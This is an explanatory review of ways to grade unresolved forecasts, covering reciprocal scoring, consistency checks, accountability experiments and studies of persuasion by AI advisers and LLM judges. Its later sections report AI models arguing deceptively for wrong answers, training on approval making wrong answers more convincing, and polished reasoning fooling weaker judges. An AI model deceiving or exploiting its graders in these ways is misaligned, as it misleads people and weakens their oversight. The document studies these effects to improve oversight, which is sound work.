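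A forecaster may also have evidence that the other team lacks, such as an article in a language few people read, and would then score best by ignoring it. The proposed remedy is large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the other team's median moves only if enough of its members believe the article.

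To discourage laziness, they suggest requiring visible contributions to team discussions and running a contest for the best rationale, with outside judges. To prevent friends on opposite teams from coordinating their answers, organisers can keep team membership anonymous or score people against several teams.

Karger and colleagues tested the incentives in a randomised experiment with 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than a month ahead. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy. Another, the reciprocal group, competed to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, people who had excelled in the ACE tournament. A control group knew that its prizes would be decided at random. On a standardised error scale where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34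 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates rather than only the middle one, the reciprocal group did significantly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61), but its improvement over the control group was still about two-thirds as large.

The experiment shows that people work about as hard to predict good forecasters as to predict events. It doesn't show that two teams can keep each other accurate, because the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for prizes based on how well their forecasts matched outcomes.

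In a second study, which came closer to the intended use, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 in the summer of 2020, both as things stood and under 13 possible policies. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies by how many lives each would save in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83.

Forecasters who agreed with each other could still be wrong. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. That was near their 75th percentile, so it was an ordinary miss. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000, nearly three times as many, by the end of September. A reciprocal score would have rewarded the forecasters who shared this error. Nobody can check the policy estimates directly, and later research supports them only in part. Later studies also found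 that banning large gatherings did relatively little, but several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. In an anonymous survey, seven of 19 participants admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concede that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They treat reciprocal scores as "silver-standard" evidence and suggest pairing each slow-resolving question with a reciprocal version, while using questions that resolve sooner to check whether the two kinds of score still agree. They expect forecasts made under reciprocal scoring to lose accuracy more slowly as the horizon lengthens, but have not yet tested this. A 2022 tournament on existential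 risk later used reciprocal scoring.

### Consistency checks

An organiser can avoid relying on other people by using consistency checks, like the one on the two parties' chances of winning an election. Paleka and Sudhir apply ten such checks to language models. One covers conditional probabilities. If A has a 50% chance, and B has a 40% chance given A, then the chance of both should be 20%.

The researchers measure each contradiction by the profit it would offer a bettor. Suppose a model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. If those were prices, a bettor could sell a $1 ticket on each, collect $1.10 and pay out only $1 whatever happened. The researchers' measure instead uses a market where prices move as the bettor trades. This puts all ten checks on the same scale and gives more weight to contradictions near 0% and 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, contradicted itself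 at least as badly as in this example on 58% of the event-and-opposite pairs built from forecasting-platform questions.

To see whether consistency predicts accuracy, they compared contradictions with Brier scores across 12 to 14 model-prompt combinations. One set of questions came from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and the other from news articles. A positive correlation in the table means that models with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores.

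| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With so few models, a correlation of 0.49 could easily be due to chance. General ability also explains part of the pattern, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets. The combined consistency measure was only slightly more informative than this exam, which doesn't test forecasting. The conditional-probability check looks much better and did well on both sets, but it was one of the best of ten checks, so luck probably accounts for some of its lead.

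A model can also easily pass consistency checks without forecasting well. For example, answering 50% to every question passes the event-and-opposite check perfectly but gives no information about which events are likely. Paleka and Sudhir built a system that adjusted the forecasts of another 2024 model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove particular kinds of contradiction. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the system targeted, but they were not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks. The researchers warn that training a model to be consistent could improve its results on the checks without improving its forecasts, and they suggest using an adversary that keeps generating new checks. Before the outcome is known, a serious contradiction is a good reason to distrust a forecast, but passing the checks is only weak evidence of accuracy.

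### How persuasion gets back in

None of these scores uses the rationale directly, but a rationale can still change the ranking if it persuades the people who supply the proxy. Suppose the crowd's median on the interest-rate question is 75% before anyone has seen the two forecasters' rationales. The 85% forecast then has the better interim grade, 0.0100 against 0.0225. The platform publishes both rationales, and the two polished pages bring the median down to 65%. The 60% forecast now has the better grade, 0.0025 against 0.0400.

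Market prices have the same weakness. Sempere and Lawsen describe a fake 2017 poll that showed the musician Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. A forecaster who disbelieved the poll and stayed at 78% would have seen their proxy score worsen from a perfect 0 to 0.0225 at the low point.

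Reciprocal scoring is especially vulnerable to persuasive rationales, because its remedies for laziness and private evidence both depend on teammates reading each other's arguments. If the same persuasive rationale reaches both teams, their medians can move together, and the problem will not show up in the scores. In surrogate scoring, a widely read rationale makes forecasters' errors correlated, but the correction assumes they are independent.

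The organiser can collect the proxy forecasts before anyone sees the rationales. In the COVID-19 study, Karger and colleagues had forecasters work alone for four days before opening the message boards. A median from those first days would be free of teammates' persuasion, and comparing it with the final median would show how far discussion had moved the group. But the early median would also miss any real evidence in the rationales, so it may be a less accurate proxy. Which median is better depends on whether reading rationales makes forecasts more accurate or only more alike, which the organiser can check by scoring both medians on resolved questions.

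## Randomised experiments that graded forecasters on results, on reasoning, or on both

Rewarding good rationales may draw effort away from the forecast, or writing them may improve the forecast. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, measured the net effect by randomly assigning 1,850 forecasters to three grading systems for ten months in the last season of the ACE tournament. The systems held forecasters accountable for their results (outcome accountability), for how they reached their forecasts (process accountability), or for both (hybrid accountability).

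### The three grading systems

The forecasters could answer up to 137 geopolitical questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They could update their probabilities and rationales until each question resolved. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams of around 13. Teams were more accurate, but the grading systems had similar effects on teams and individuals, so the researchers analysed both groups together.

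The researchers told the outcome group to aim for accuracy by whatever method worked. They told the process group that they would be graded on the quality of their forecasting process, and that bad luck on a question couldn't lower their grade. They told the hybrid group that accuracy and process would count equally.

All three groups took the same 90-minute online course, called CHAMPS KNOW after its ten pieces of advice. The advice later served as a standard for rating rationales.

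| Letter | Advice |
|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes: find similar past cases and work out how often the event happened |
| H | Hunt for information |
| A | Adjust forecasts as news arrives and time passes |
| M | Look for mathematical and statistical models |
| P | Post-mortems: review past mistakes and successes |
| S | Select the right effort: spend time on the questions where it is likeliest to pay off |
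| K | Know the power players, including their goals and constraints |
| N | Norms and protocols: check the laws and institutional rules that shape events |
| O | Other perspectives: consider popular movements, cultural conflicts and other pressure from below |
| W | Wildcards: allow for uncertainty that no research can remove |

A rater can easily see whether a rationale uses similar past cases. Post-mortems and decisions about where to spend effort involve many questions, so a rater can learn little about them from a single rationale.

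The process score ran from 0 to 100, with half the points for behaviour and half for ratings. The researchers chose behavioural measures that had correlated with accuracy in the three earlier seasons: forecasts per question, links in rationales, clicks on news stories, and the number of rationales that a forecaster had marked as "key comments". Teams had some extra measures. Forecasters knew the general method but not the exact measures, which made the score harder to game. Anyone who knew that updates earned points could have moved a forecast from 70% to 71% and back to gain points.

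The other half came from number-blind ratings by forecasters outside the experiment, who had taken the same course and were not competing with the people they rated. The raters did not know who had written each key comment. They scored it from one to five for how useful it was for their own forecasts and how insightfully it applied CHAMPS KNOW. Each comment received about 11 ratings on average, and the researchers corrected for harsh and lenient raters.

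In the hybrid grade, accuracy therefore had a nominal weight of 50%, behaviour 25% and ratings 25%. Raters couldn't see the probability, so hybrid forecasters had little reason to misreport it to get higher ratings. The process group's grade didn't depend on accuracy, so a careless probability didn't lower it.

The incentives the researchers describe were feedback and recognition. Outcome forecasters received Brier scores as their questions resolved, about three times a month, along with an accuracy ranking. Process forecasters received monthly process scores and examples of highly rated rationales, and the best could become "Super Process Analysts", a title modelled on the tournament's superforecasters. Hybrid forecasters received both kinds of score. Process forecasters also learned how their questions had resolved, but they received a detailed breakdown of their Brier scores only at the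 end of the season. The groups differed in feedback as well as in what the grade rewarded, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

The paper's appendix reproduces the feedback letter to process forecasters. The letter's first sentence says that their grade will depend on accuracy, but the rest describes only process scores. That sentence may be a mistake, but if forecasters received it, it could have made the difference between the groups less clear.

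### Accuracy

Process grading produced the least accurate forecasts. The Brier scores below use the doubled scale, which runs from 0 to 2. The third and fifth columns give differences from the outcome group.

| Group | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Individual Brier score, relative to outcome group | Readings that led the reader to update | Usefulness rating, relative to outcome group |
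|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | – | 8.2% | – |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | −0.002 | 9.9% | +0.14 |
| Process | 0.330 | +0.018 | 10.6% | +0.17 |

The process group's average forecast had a Brier score 19% higher than the outcome group's. The difference between individuals in the two groups was only about 5%, and just barely statistically significant. When the researchers measured error as the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, the difference between individuals was not significant.

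A regression in the *Appendix* gives a clearer result for individuals. It predicts each forecaster's average standardised Brier score, where higher scores mean worse accuracy. Relative to outcome accountability, the coefficients are 0.098 for process accountability and 0.037 for hybrid accountability, so accuracy was worse under both. Working in a team has a coefficient of −0.095, so it improved accuracy by about as much as process accountability reduced it.

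The hybrid coefficient is not statistically significant. Its standard error is 0.021, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.08. The harm from hybrid grading could have ranged from none to most of the harm from process grading.

The same regression includes the number of CHAMPS KNOW concepts that forecasters reported using, which averaged 1.6 per rationale, so the process coefficient compares forecasters who reported equal numbers of concepts. Each extra concept was associated with a score 0.040 lower (better) in all three groups. If process forecasters reported more concepts, the overall difference between the groups was smaller than 0.098. For example, the difference would be 0.078 if they reported half a concept more per rationale.

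Forecasters who used the checklist more tended to be more accurate, but rewarding its use did not help. This may be because those who chose to apply more concepts were also more careful in other ways. A reward for applying concepts could increase their use without making forecasters more careful.

The researchers also compared outcome accountability with no accountability, and the average forecasts scored 0.282 and 0.411 respectively. The difference is large, but the evidence is weaker. The control group used a separate platform and received no training or feedback. The researchers describe random assignment on that platform in one place, but elsewhere warn that the control group was not randomly assigned and that the groups were poorly matched. Training probably doesn't explain the difference, because outcome-accountable forecasters did about equally well with and without it (0.277 and 0.269).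 Feedback or differences between the people in the two groups might still explain it.

### Change over the season

Chang and colleagues expected process accountability to help forecasters at first, because guidelines protect beginners from common mistakes, and to hinder them later. The models in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* support the prediction of later harm more strongly than that of early benefit. Individuals in the process and outcome groups were almost equally accurate on early-season questions, with a difference of 0.001, but the outcome group did better on later ones. Hybrid forecasters did about as well as the outcome group throughout.

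The outcome group's average forecast also increased its lead between each question's opening and closing, by 0.042 in Brier score over the process group and 0.032 over the hybrid group. On plain distance, the lead grew by more, 0.121 and 0.085. Plain distance rewards extreme forecasts, so the outcome group was probably becoming more confident as questions neared their end. The Brier results suggest that this confidence was justified. But these estimates are probably less precise than reported, because they rely on daily scores, and a group's forecast usually changes little from one day to the next.

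Dropout makes the size of this effect somewhat uncertain. Among people working alone, 86% of the outcome group stayed to the end, compared with 78% of the process group. If the less accurate process forecasters were the ones who left, process grading reduced accuracy by more than the results show, and if the more accurate ones left, it reduced accuracy by less.

### What happened to the rationales

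Process grading led forecasters to write rationales that raters found more useful and that were more likely to lead a reader to update a forecast. Most of the higher rating was explained by the length of the comments and the number of CHAMPS KNOW concepts forecasters reported. Controlling for both reduced the process group's advantage from 0.17 points to 0.01.

Process rationales changed more minds, but the average improvement in accuracy per update was similar whichever group had written the rationale. Across all groups, 85% of updates made the reader more accurate. Longer rationales might have persuaded more readers by sounding thorough, but these results don't suggest that they misled readers. Chang and colleagues warn that people may misjudge how much they learn from each other's explanations.

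The hybrid system looks like a reasonable compromise for an organiser who wants both good probabilities and useful rationales. Compared with the outcome group, the hybrid group showed 71% of the process group's gain in persuasiveness and 38% of its loss in the accuracy of the average forecast. The researchers tested only an even split between accuracy and process, so a smaller weight on process might work even better.

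These experiments randomly varied what each forecaster's grade depended on, but not what the raters saw. They therefore show how a grading system changes forecasts and rationales, but not how far a persuasive rationale sways raters (persuasion bias).

### Why the laboratory had favoured process grading

Chang and colleagues' result went against much of the earlier research. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, reviews psychological experiments that emphasised the benefits of process accountability. Most of these experiments lasted a single session and used stable tasks whose answers the experimenters knew. In three experiments reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that the kind of task matters.

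De Langhe describes the same experiments in a thesis, *Contingencies*. Students predicted the popularity of mobile phones designed for elderly people. In the first experiment, the phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. The 131 students made 120 predictions and learned the correct answer after each one. The process group expected an interview about how they made their predictions, and the outcome group expected a grade for accuracy alone.

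In the simple version of the task, each feature added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity, such as three points for one feature, two for another and one for a third. In the complex version, a feature could help or hurt depending on the others. A phone with none or all three of the favourable features scored 1 out of 8, while a phone with only the strongest feature scored 7. Process accountability reduced errors in the simple version and made no significant difference in the complex one.

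The second experiment, with 87 students, showed the same pattern. On a ten-point popularity scale, the typical error in the simple task was 2.46 for the process group and 2.73 for the outcome group. In the third experiment, which had 86 students and used only a simple task, the errors were 1.38 and 1.71.

De Langhe and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways of making a judgment. People can learn a separate rule for each feature and add up the effects, or they can remember similar cases and expect a similar result. The rules work only when the effects are additive, while remembering cases can work in both versions. In the third experiment, the researchers fitted a mathematical model of each method to the students' predictions. Under process accountability, students with a less analytical thinking style followed rules more consistently and became more accurate, while students who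 already liked to think analytically gained little. Process accountability had no significant effect on the use of remembered cases.

These experiments found that outcome grading did worse than process grading in simple tasks, but found no advantage for either in the complex task. So even if geopolitics is complex, they can't by themselves explain why forecasters graded on process did worse in the tournament. They also had no group without accountability, so the difference in simple tasks could mean that process grading helped or that outcome grading hurt.

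In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) used a learning task where outcomes were partly random. They found that process accountability made people stick too closely to the rules, while outcome accountability made them stray too far. Which error is worse depends on how good the rules are. Suppose a rule gives the right answer 70% of the time. Someone who goes against it at random on 30% of questions will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. But if the rule's accuracy falls to 40%, someone who always follows it does worse than chance. They also found in two further experiments that group norms could reduce both kinds of error.

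The tournament results may reflect excessive conformity in the process group. The squared error of a group's average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts, so averaging helps more when members disagree more. The process group trailed the outcome group by 0.053 on the average forecast but by only 0.018 on individual forecasts, as would be expected if its members made more similar forecasts. This evidence is only suggestive because the two analyses weight days and questions differently.

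Process forecasters' raters were anonymous, but the forecasters also knew a good deal about what the raters wanted, because they had a checklist and monthly examples of rationales that had scored well. In an interview with Beck (2017), Philip Tetlock, one of the experiment's researchers, said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. In his view, accountability helps when people answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said. A process grade with less guidance might have encouraged more independent thinking, though the rationales might also have been less useful.

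### The dispute over intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies must also choose whether to judge analysts on results, reasoning or both. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists the eight standards that the US Director of National Intelligence set for analysts in 2007. Seven concern how analysts reason and write, such as describing the quality of their sources, separating evidence from assumptions and considering alternatives. The eighth is to make accurate judgments, with the caveat that accuracy can be difficult to establish.

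One argument for this emphasis on process is that it is fairer, because analysts can't control events. Punishing them for bad luck may also teach them to stay close to the consensus or to claim that a failed forecast was wrong only about the timing. Accuracy measures also encourage gaming. At the food company H. J. Heinz, managers who earned bonuses only when profits rose from the year before shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services, at a cost to the company. Analysts could similarly fill their records with easy questions or withhold useful information from colleagues competing with them.

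Tetlock and Mellers also set out seven objections to measuring the accuracy of political forecasts:

- A good warning can prevent the event it predicts and then look wrong. The computer failures that people feared in 2000 are a disputed example.
- A bad warning can cause the event it predicts, as when harsh measures against a peaceful group turn it hostile.
- An unexpected shock can make a sound analysis look wrong.
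- A shock can also make a far-fetched theory look right.
- Deadlines are arbitrary. Someone who said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would collapse within ten years, but not within five, was wrong on the second point and still closer than most experts.
- Nobody can check a forecast of what a policy would do if the government never adopts it.
- Analysts may exaggerate a threat on purpose, because missing a real one would be far worse than a false alarm.

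Supporters of outcome accountability reply that a rough measure with known flaws is much better than none. They argue that process standards can become ritual, with colleagues approving each other's work and analysts putting their effort into looking rigorous. Accuracy records also protect dissenters, because an analyst whom managers dismiss as careless for rejecting the consensus can later point to a better score.

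Proper scoring rules deal with some of the seven objections better than others. The two objections about shocks are about luck, which averages out over enough independent questions. Deadlines matter less if analysts give separate probabilities for five and ten years. If everyone answers the same questions, nobody gains by choosing easy ones. The objections about policy are harder to meet, because an organiser who asks what will happen if the government does nothing can't score the answer if the government acts.

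The last objection rests on confusing a probability with a decision. An analyst who believes an attack is 20% likely but reports 60% to make sure someone acts worsens their expected Brier score by 0.4² = 0.16. The analyst can report 20% and leave policymakers to decide whether that is high enough to act on. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, recommend accuracy measures that separate these two judgments.

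They argue that without such measures, agencies face a crude kind of outcome accountability anyway. Critics blamed US agencies for failing to predict the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. An agency under this pressure can raise or lower its threshold for issuing warnings, which trades one kind of error for the other without making its analysts better at telling real threats from false ones. Hindsight makes the blame harsher, because people who know what happened tend to exaggerate how predictable it was. Probabilities recorded before the event would show what the analysts thought, and scores across hundreds of questions would show how typical a single famous failure was.

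The later tournament experiment, which Tetlock and Mellers helped to run, weakens the fear that grading people on results makes them worse forecasters. It is less informative about gaming, because the organisers wrote the questions and chose ones with clear answers, and no forecaster's salary or promotion depended on the score. Analysts in an agency would have stronger reasons than the volunteers to look for tricks like Heinz's early shipments.

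## Experiments that show or hide the argument from the judge

To measure persuasion bias, researchers have to vary what the judge sees, which Chang and colleagues didn't do. Others have done it many times, mostly with quiz questions, factual claims and computer code instead of forecasts. The results give a rough idea of how much less accurate judges are when they miss a good argument or believe a bad one.

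### Advisers who give only a number

A confident number can persuade people without any rationale. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and the second and third showed that an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the adviser was. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic.

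Hiding the rationale doesn't remove persuasion if a person still grades the probabilities by eye, because a preference for confident forecasts can lead people to choose the worse forecaster. If every stock has a 70% chance of rising, an adviser who always says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and one who always says 90% has a worse score of 0.25. A proper scoring rule removes persuasion from the grading, but it can be applied only once the outcomes are known.

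Some people resist the heuristic. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that reflective thinkers rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seems very predictable. Advisers who made several predictions also seemed more expert when their confidence varied, even if it was lower on average. Varying confidence is a sensible cue, since a good forecaster should be surer about some questions than others, but anyone can produce it by varying their numbers at random.

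A track record should be a better guide than confidence. *Evaluating expert advice in forecasting* (Önkal, Gönül and colleagues) reports four experiments in which people gave more weight to advice than a control group did when its source had a record of accurate forecasts. But people don't always adjust to a bad record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this with LLM advisers. When participants got no feedback on the advice, the model's advice led them to reverse their answers 89% of the time if they had started with low confidence and 44% of the time if they had started with high confidence. Reliance fell to about the level of chance (21%) only when people started out very confident and received feedback that the model was consistently unhelpful. Someone grading an unresolved forecast gets no feedback on that forecast, and may have little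 on the forecaster.

### Advice with an explanation

Explanations can make wrong advice more harmful. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate on the questions ChatGPT got wrong.

A newer experiment shows how explanations can appear to improve judgment when they mostly increase agreement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people followed an AI's advice when it was right or overrode it when it was wrong. They did so 61.8% of the time when they saw only the overall advice, 63.9% when they also saw an explanation, and 66.9% when they saw both an explanation and a breakdown of the advice by type of data.

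Nearly all of this gain came from people agreeing with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The paper's analysis implies that the AI was right about 75% of the time. Between the first condition and the last, people must have followed correct advice about 10 percentage points more often and overridden wrong advice about 8 points less often. Because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice, the net effect was a gain. The same change in behaviour would have gained people less than one point if the AI had been right half the time, and lost them about four if it had been right a quarter of the time.

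The explanations barely helped people tell good forecasts from bad ones, which a grader ranking several forecasts has to do. Trusting a usually reliable source more may still benefit someone deciding whether to act on a single forecast.

### No adviser or one advocate

The clearest measurements of both drawbacks in people come from Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Of the 1,242 people they recruited, 888 took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024. On each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading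 them.

People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose about 12 points, to 82.4%, when Claude argued for the right answer and fell about 15 points, to 55.1%, when it argued deceptively for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects, with accuracies of 78.0% and 62.4%. On these figures, listening to Claude improves accuracy on average if it argues for the right answer more than 55% of the time.

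That threshold doesn't apply directly to grading forecasts. People working alone didn't know which answer the persuader favoured, so the comparison combines the effect of the argument with the effect of learning someone else's answer. In number-only grading, the grader still sees the forecaster's number but not the argument.

Talking to Claude also made people overconfident. People working alone reported 66.5% confidence on average, slightly below their accuracy. Those who talked to Claude reported 78.9%, but their accuracy was only about 69%, averaged over its truthful and deceptive arguments. A grader in that position would be more confident in their grades without grading more accurately.

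Claude wrote about 70 words per conversation, compared with 14 for human persuaders. But when the researchers analysed length, emotional tone and several kinds of wording together, only words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", explained a significant part of Claude's advantage over people. This looks like the confidence heuristic in written text, though the analysis was exploratory and counted words but ignored their context.

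Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, mostly because people grew less willing to follow it when it was wrong. After someone had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's argument, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. So people could learn to distrust Claude from questions whose answers they knew. An organiser could imitate this by mixing resolved questions into a grader's workload and showing the answers afterwards. That might teach graders which forecasters or styles of argument to distrust, if the same ones appear in the unresolved questions.

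### When the judge hears both sides

Researchers who study how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are call the single advocate a consultant. They often compare consultancy with debate, where two advocates argue for opposite answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. When the consultants were people, many of the judges' errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

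Two of those early studies differ on how much debate helps. Khan and colleagues (2024) found clear gains when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't. They also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains on tasks where the judge could see all the material. Debate therefore seems to help partly by giving the judge evidence they lack. A forecaster's rationale can do that too, for instance by citing a court date or a poll that the grader has missed.

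Later experiments have also had mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing AI arguments. A debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a consultant lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Accuracy fell further, from 65.5% to 52.6%, among judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 when the consultant disagreed with their initial view.

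*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related topics, the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant. Among LLM judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance.

Hearing both sides can also improve people's answers while making their probabilities worse. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. An older OpenAI model was right on three of each person's four questions. Everyone could question the model, but half first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

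People started at 55% accuracy and reached 71% after talking to the model. They would have done better by copying its answer every time. Those who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. On the questions the model got wrong, those who had read both arguments did significantly better, because they followed it less. The average shift toward the model's answer would have moved someone from 50% confidence in that answer to about 74% if they had read both arguments, and to 83% if they hadn't.

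But the people who read both arguments had worse Brier scores, at 0.376 compared with 0.329. They were probably too cautious on the three-quarters of questions where the model was right. This is one of the few experiments here that scored probabilities, and its result is a reason not to judge a grading method only by how often the judge picks the right side.

### A critic instead of an opponent

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a setup closer to grading sincere work. A strong model wrote an answer it had chosen itself, and a weaker LLM judge decided whether the answer was correct. The judge saw the answer alone, with its author's defence, or with comments from a critic free to agree or disagree.

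The table shows macro-F1 scores for 976 programming problems. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The author and the critic were both copies of Qwen3.5-122B. One judge was a smaller model from the same family, and the other was another copy of Qwen3.5-122B.

| What the judge sees | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
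|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Answer and the author's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Answer and the critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The author's defence barely helped either judge. A single independent critique helped the smaller judge a great deal, and further rounds of argument added nothing. Debate beat the author's defence alone in three of the five model pairs tested and made no clear difference in the other two. In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judges often stopped checking answers themselves once they had a critic to summarise. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one.

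Warning the judge about persuasion didn't help either. The researchers originally told the judge to treat the author's defence as biased and to verify everything independently. When they removed these and some related instructions, the smaller judge's score rose from 0.661 to 0.746 on answers alone and from 0.692 to 0.774 with the author's defence. The warnings had been leading it to reject correct answers.

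A critic can show that a program fails on a particular input, and the judge can confirm it, but a critic of a forecast can give the judge less to check. In the interest-rate example, a critic could point out that the two-page rationale never says how often the bank has cut rates in similar conditions, and the judge could look that up. But nothing the judge looks up before June will settle whether 60% was a good forecast. Elasky and colleagues say they have not tested whether their result extends to tasks that are harder to verify.

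Persuasion bias matters more when grades are used for training. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training language models on human approval made their wrong answers more convincing. This suggests that experiments with ordinary models may understate the bias in systems trained to please a grader. Fabien Roger proposed a tougher test in 2024, in which the model chooses a side and training rewards it for how strongly the evaluator believes it. Recchia and colleagues mention this test but didn't train their own model that way.

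Approving a wrong answer is especially harmful in training because it rewards the reasoning behind that answer. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often than with the author's defence alone. But the researchers measured only the accuracy of the grades, so it isn't known whether training on those grades would improve models.

### LLM judges with and without the reasoning

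*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) reports nearly the comparison that forecast graders need. One LLM answered a question, and other LLMs judged the same answer with and without the reasoning behind it. The judges replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not.

The table shows some of the results on 500 short factual questions, such as when Toyota first came to the United States. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that the judge approved, calculated from the paper's error rates.

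| Who wrote the answer and reasoning | Judge | Total error, without → with reasoning | Wrong answers approved, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 42% → 67% | 50% → 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 26% → 26% | 30% → 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24% → 16% | 29% → 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 24% → 49% | 23% → 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 12% → 48% | 17% → 87% |
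| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% → 44% | 12% → 63% |

When Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote the reasoning, the strongest judge used it to find mistakes, while the weakest judge believed it. Claude's judgments improved, but the share of correct answers it rejected also rose, from 9% to 44%. When the stronger DeepSeek model wrote the reasoning, every judge became much less accurate. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when its answer is wrong. If so, using a better judge won't solve the problem for long, because better forecasters will also write better arguments for their mistakes.

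When the Qwen3-8B judge could read the reasoning, its error on its own model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 25% to 5%. But 94% of the answers were correct and the judge approved 99% of them, so it could reach a low error without telling right answers from wrong ones. On 140 harder problems, half with wrong answers, reading the reasoning raised its error from 32% to 42%. GPT-4o's error also rose, from 4% to 10%, although one weak judge, Llama3-8B, improved. An organiser who tests a judge mainly on good work could easily miss that showing it the reasoning can make it less accurate.

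The researchers also inserted four true but irrelevant facts into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. These facts shouldn't affect whether the answer is correct, but GPT-4o's approval rate fell from 49% to 18% when they came at the beginning, and only to 39% when they came at the end. The judges seem to have graded the text's flow as well as its content.

Tu and colleagues made the judges give a verdict without reasoning first. Their judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones that can reason and look things up may be harder to fool. On the other hand, the reasoning they judged came from models trying to answer the question, whereas a forecaster who knows that a judge will read the rationale has a reason to make it persuasive.

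### How far the results carry to forecasts

Almost all of these experiments used questions that already had answers, so judges could sometimes reject an argument because they knew a fact that contradicted it. Graders of unresolved forecasts can check the facts in a rationale, but they can't know the outcome.

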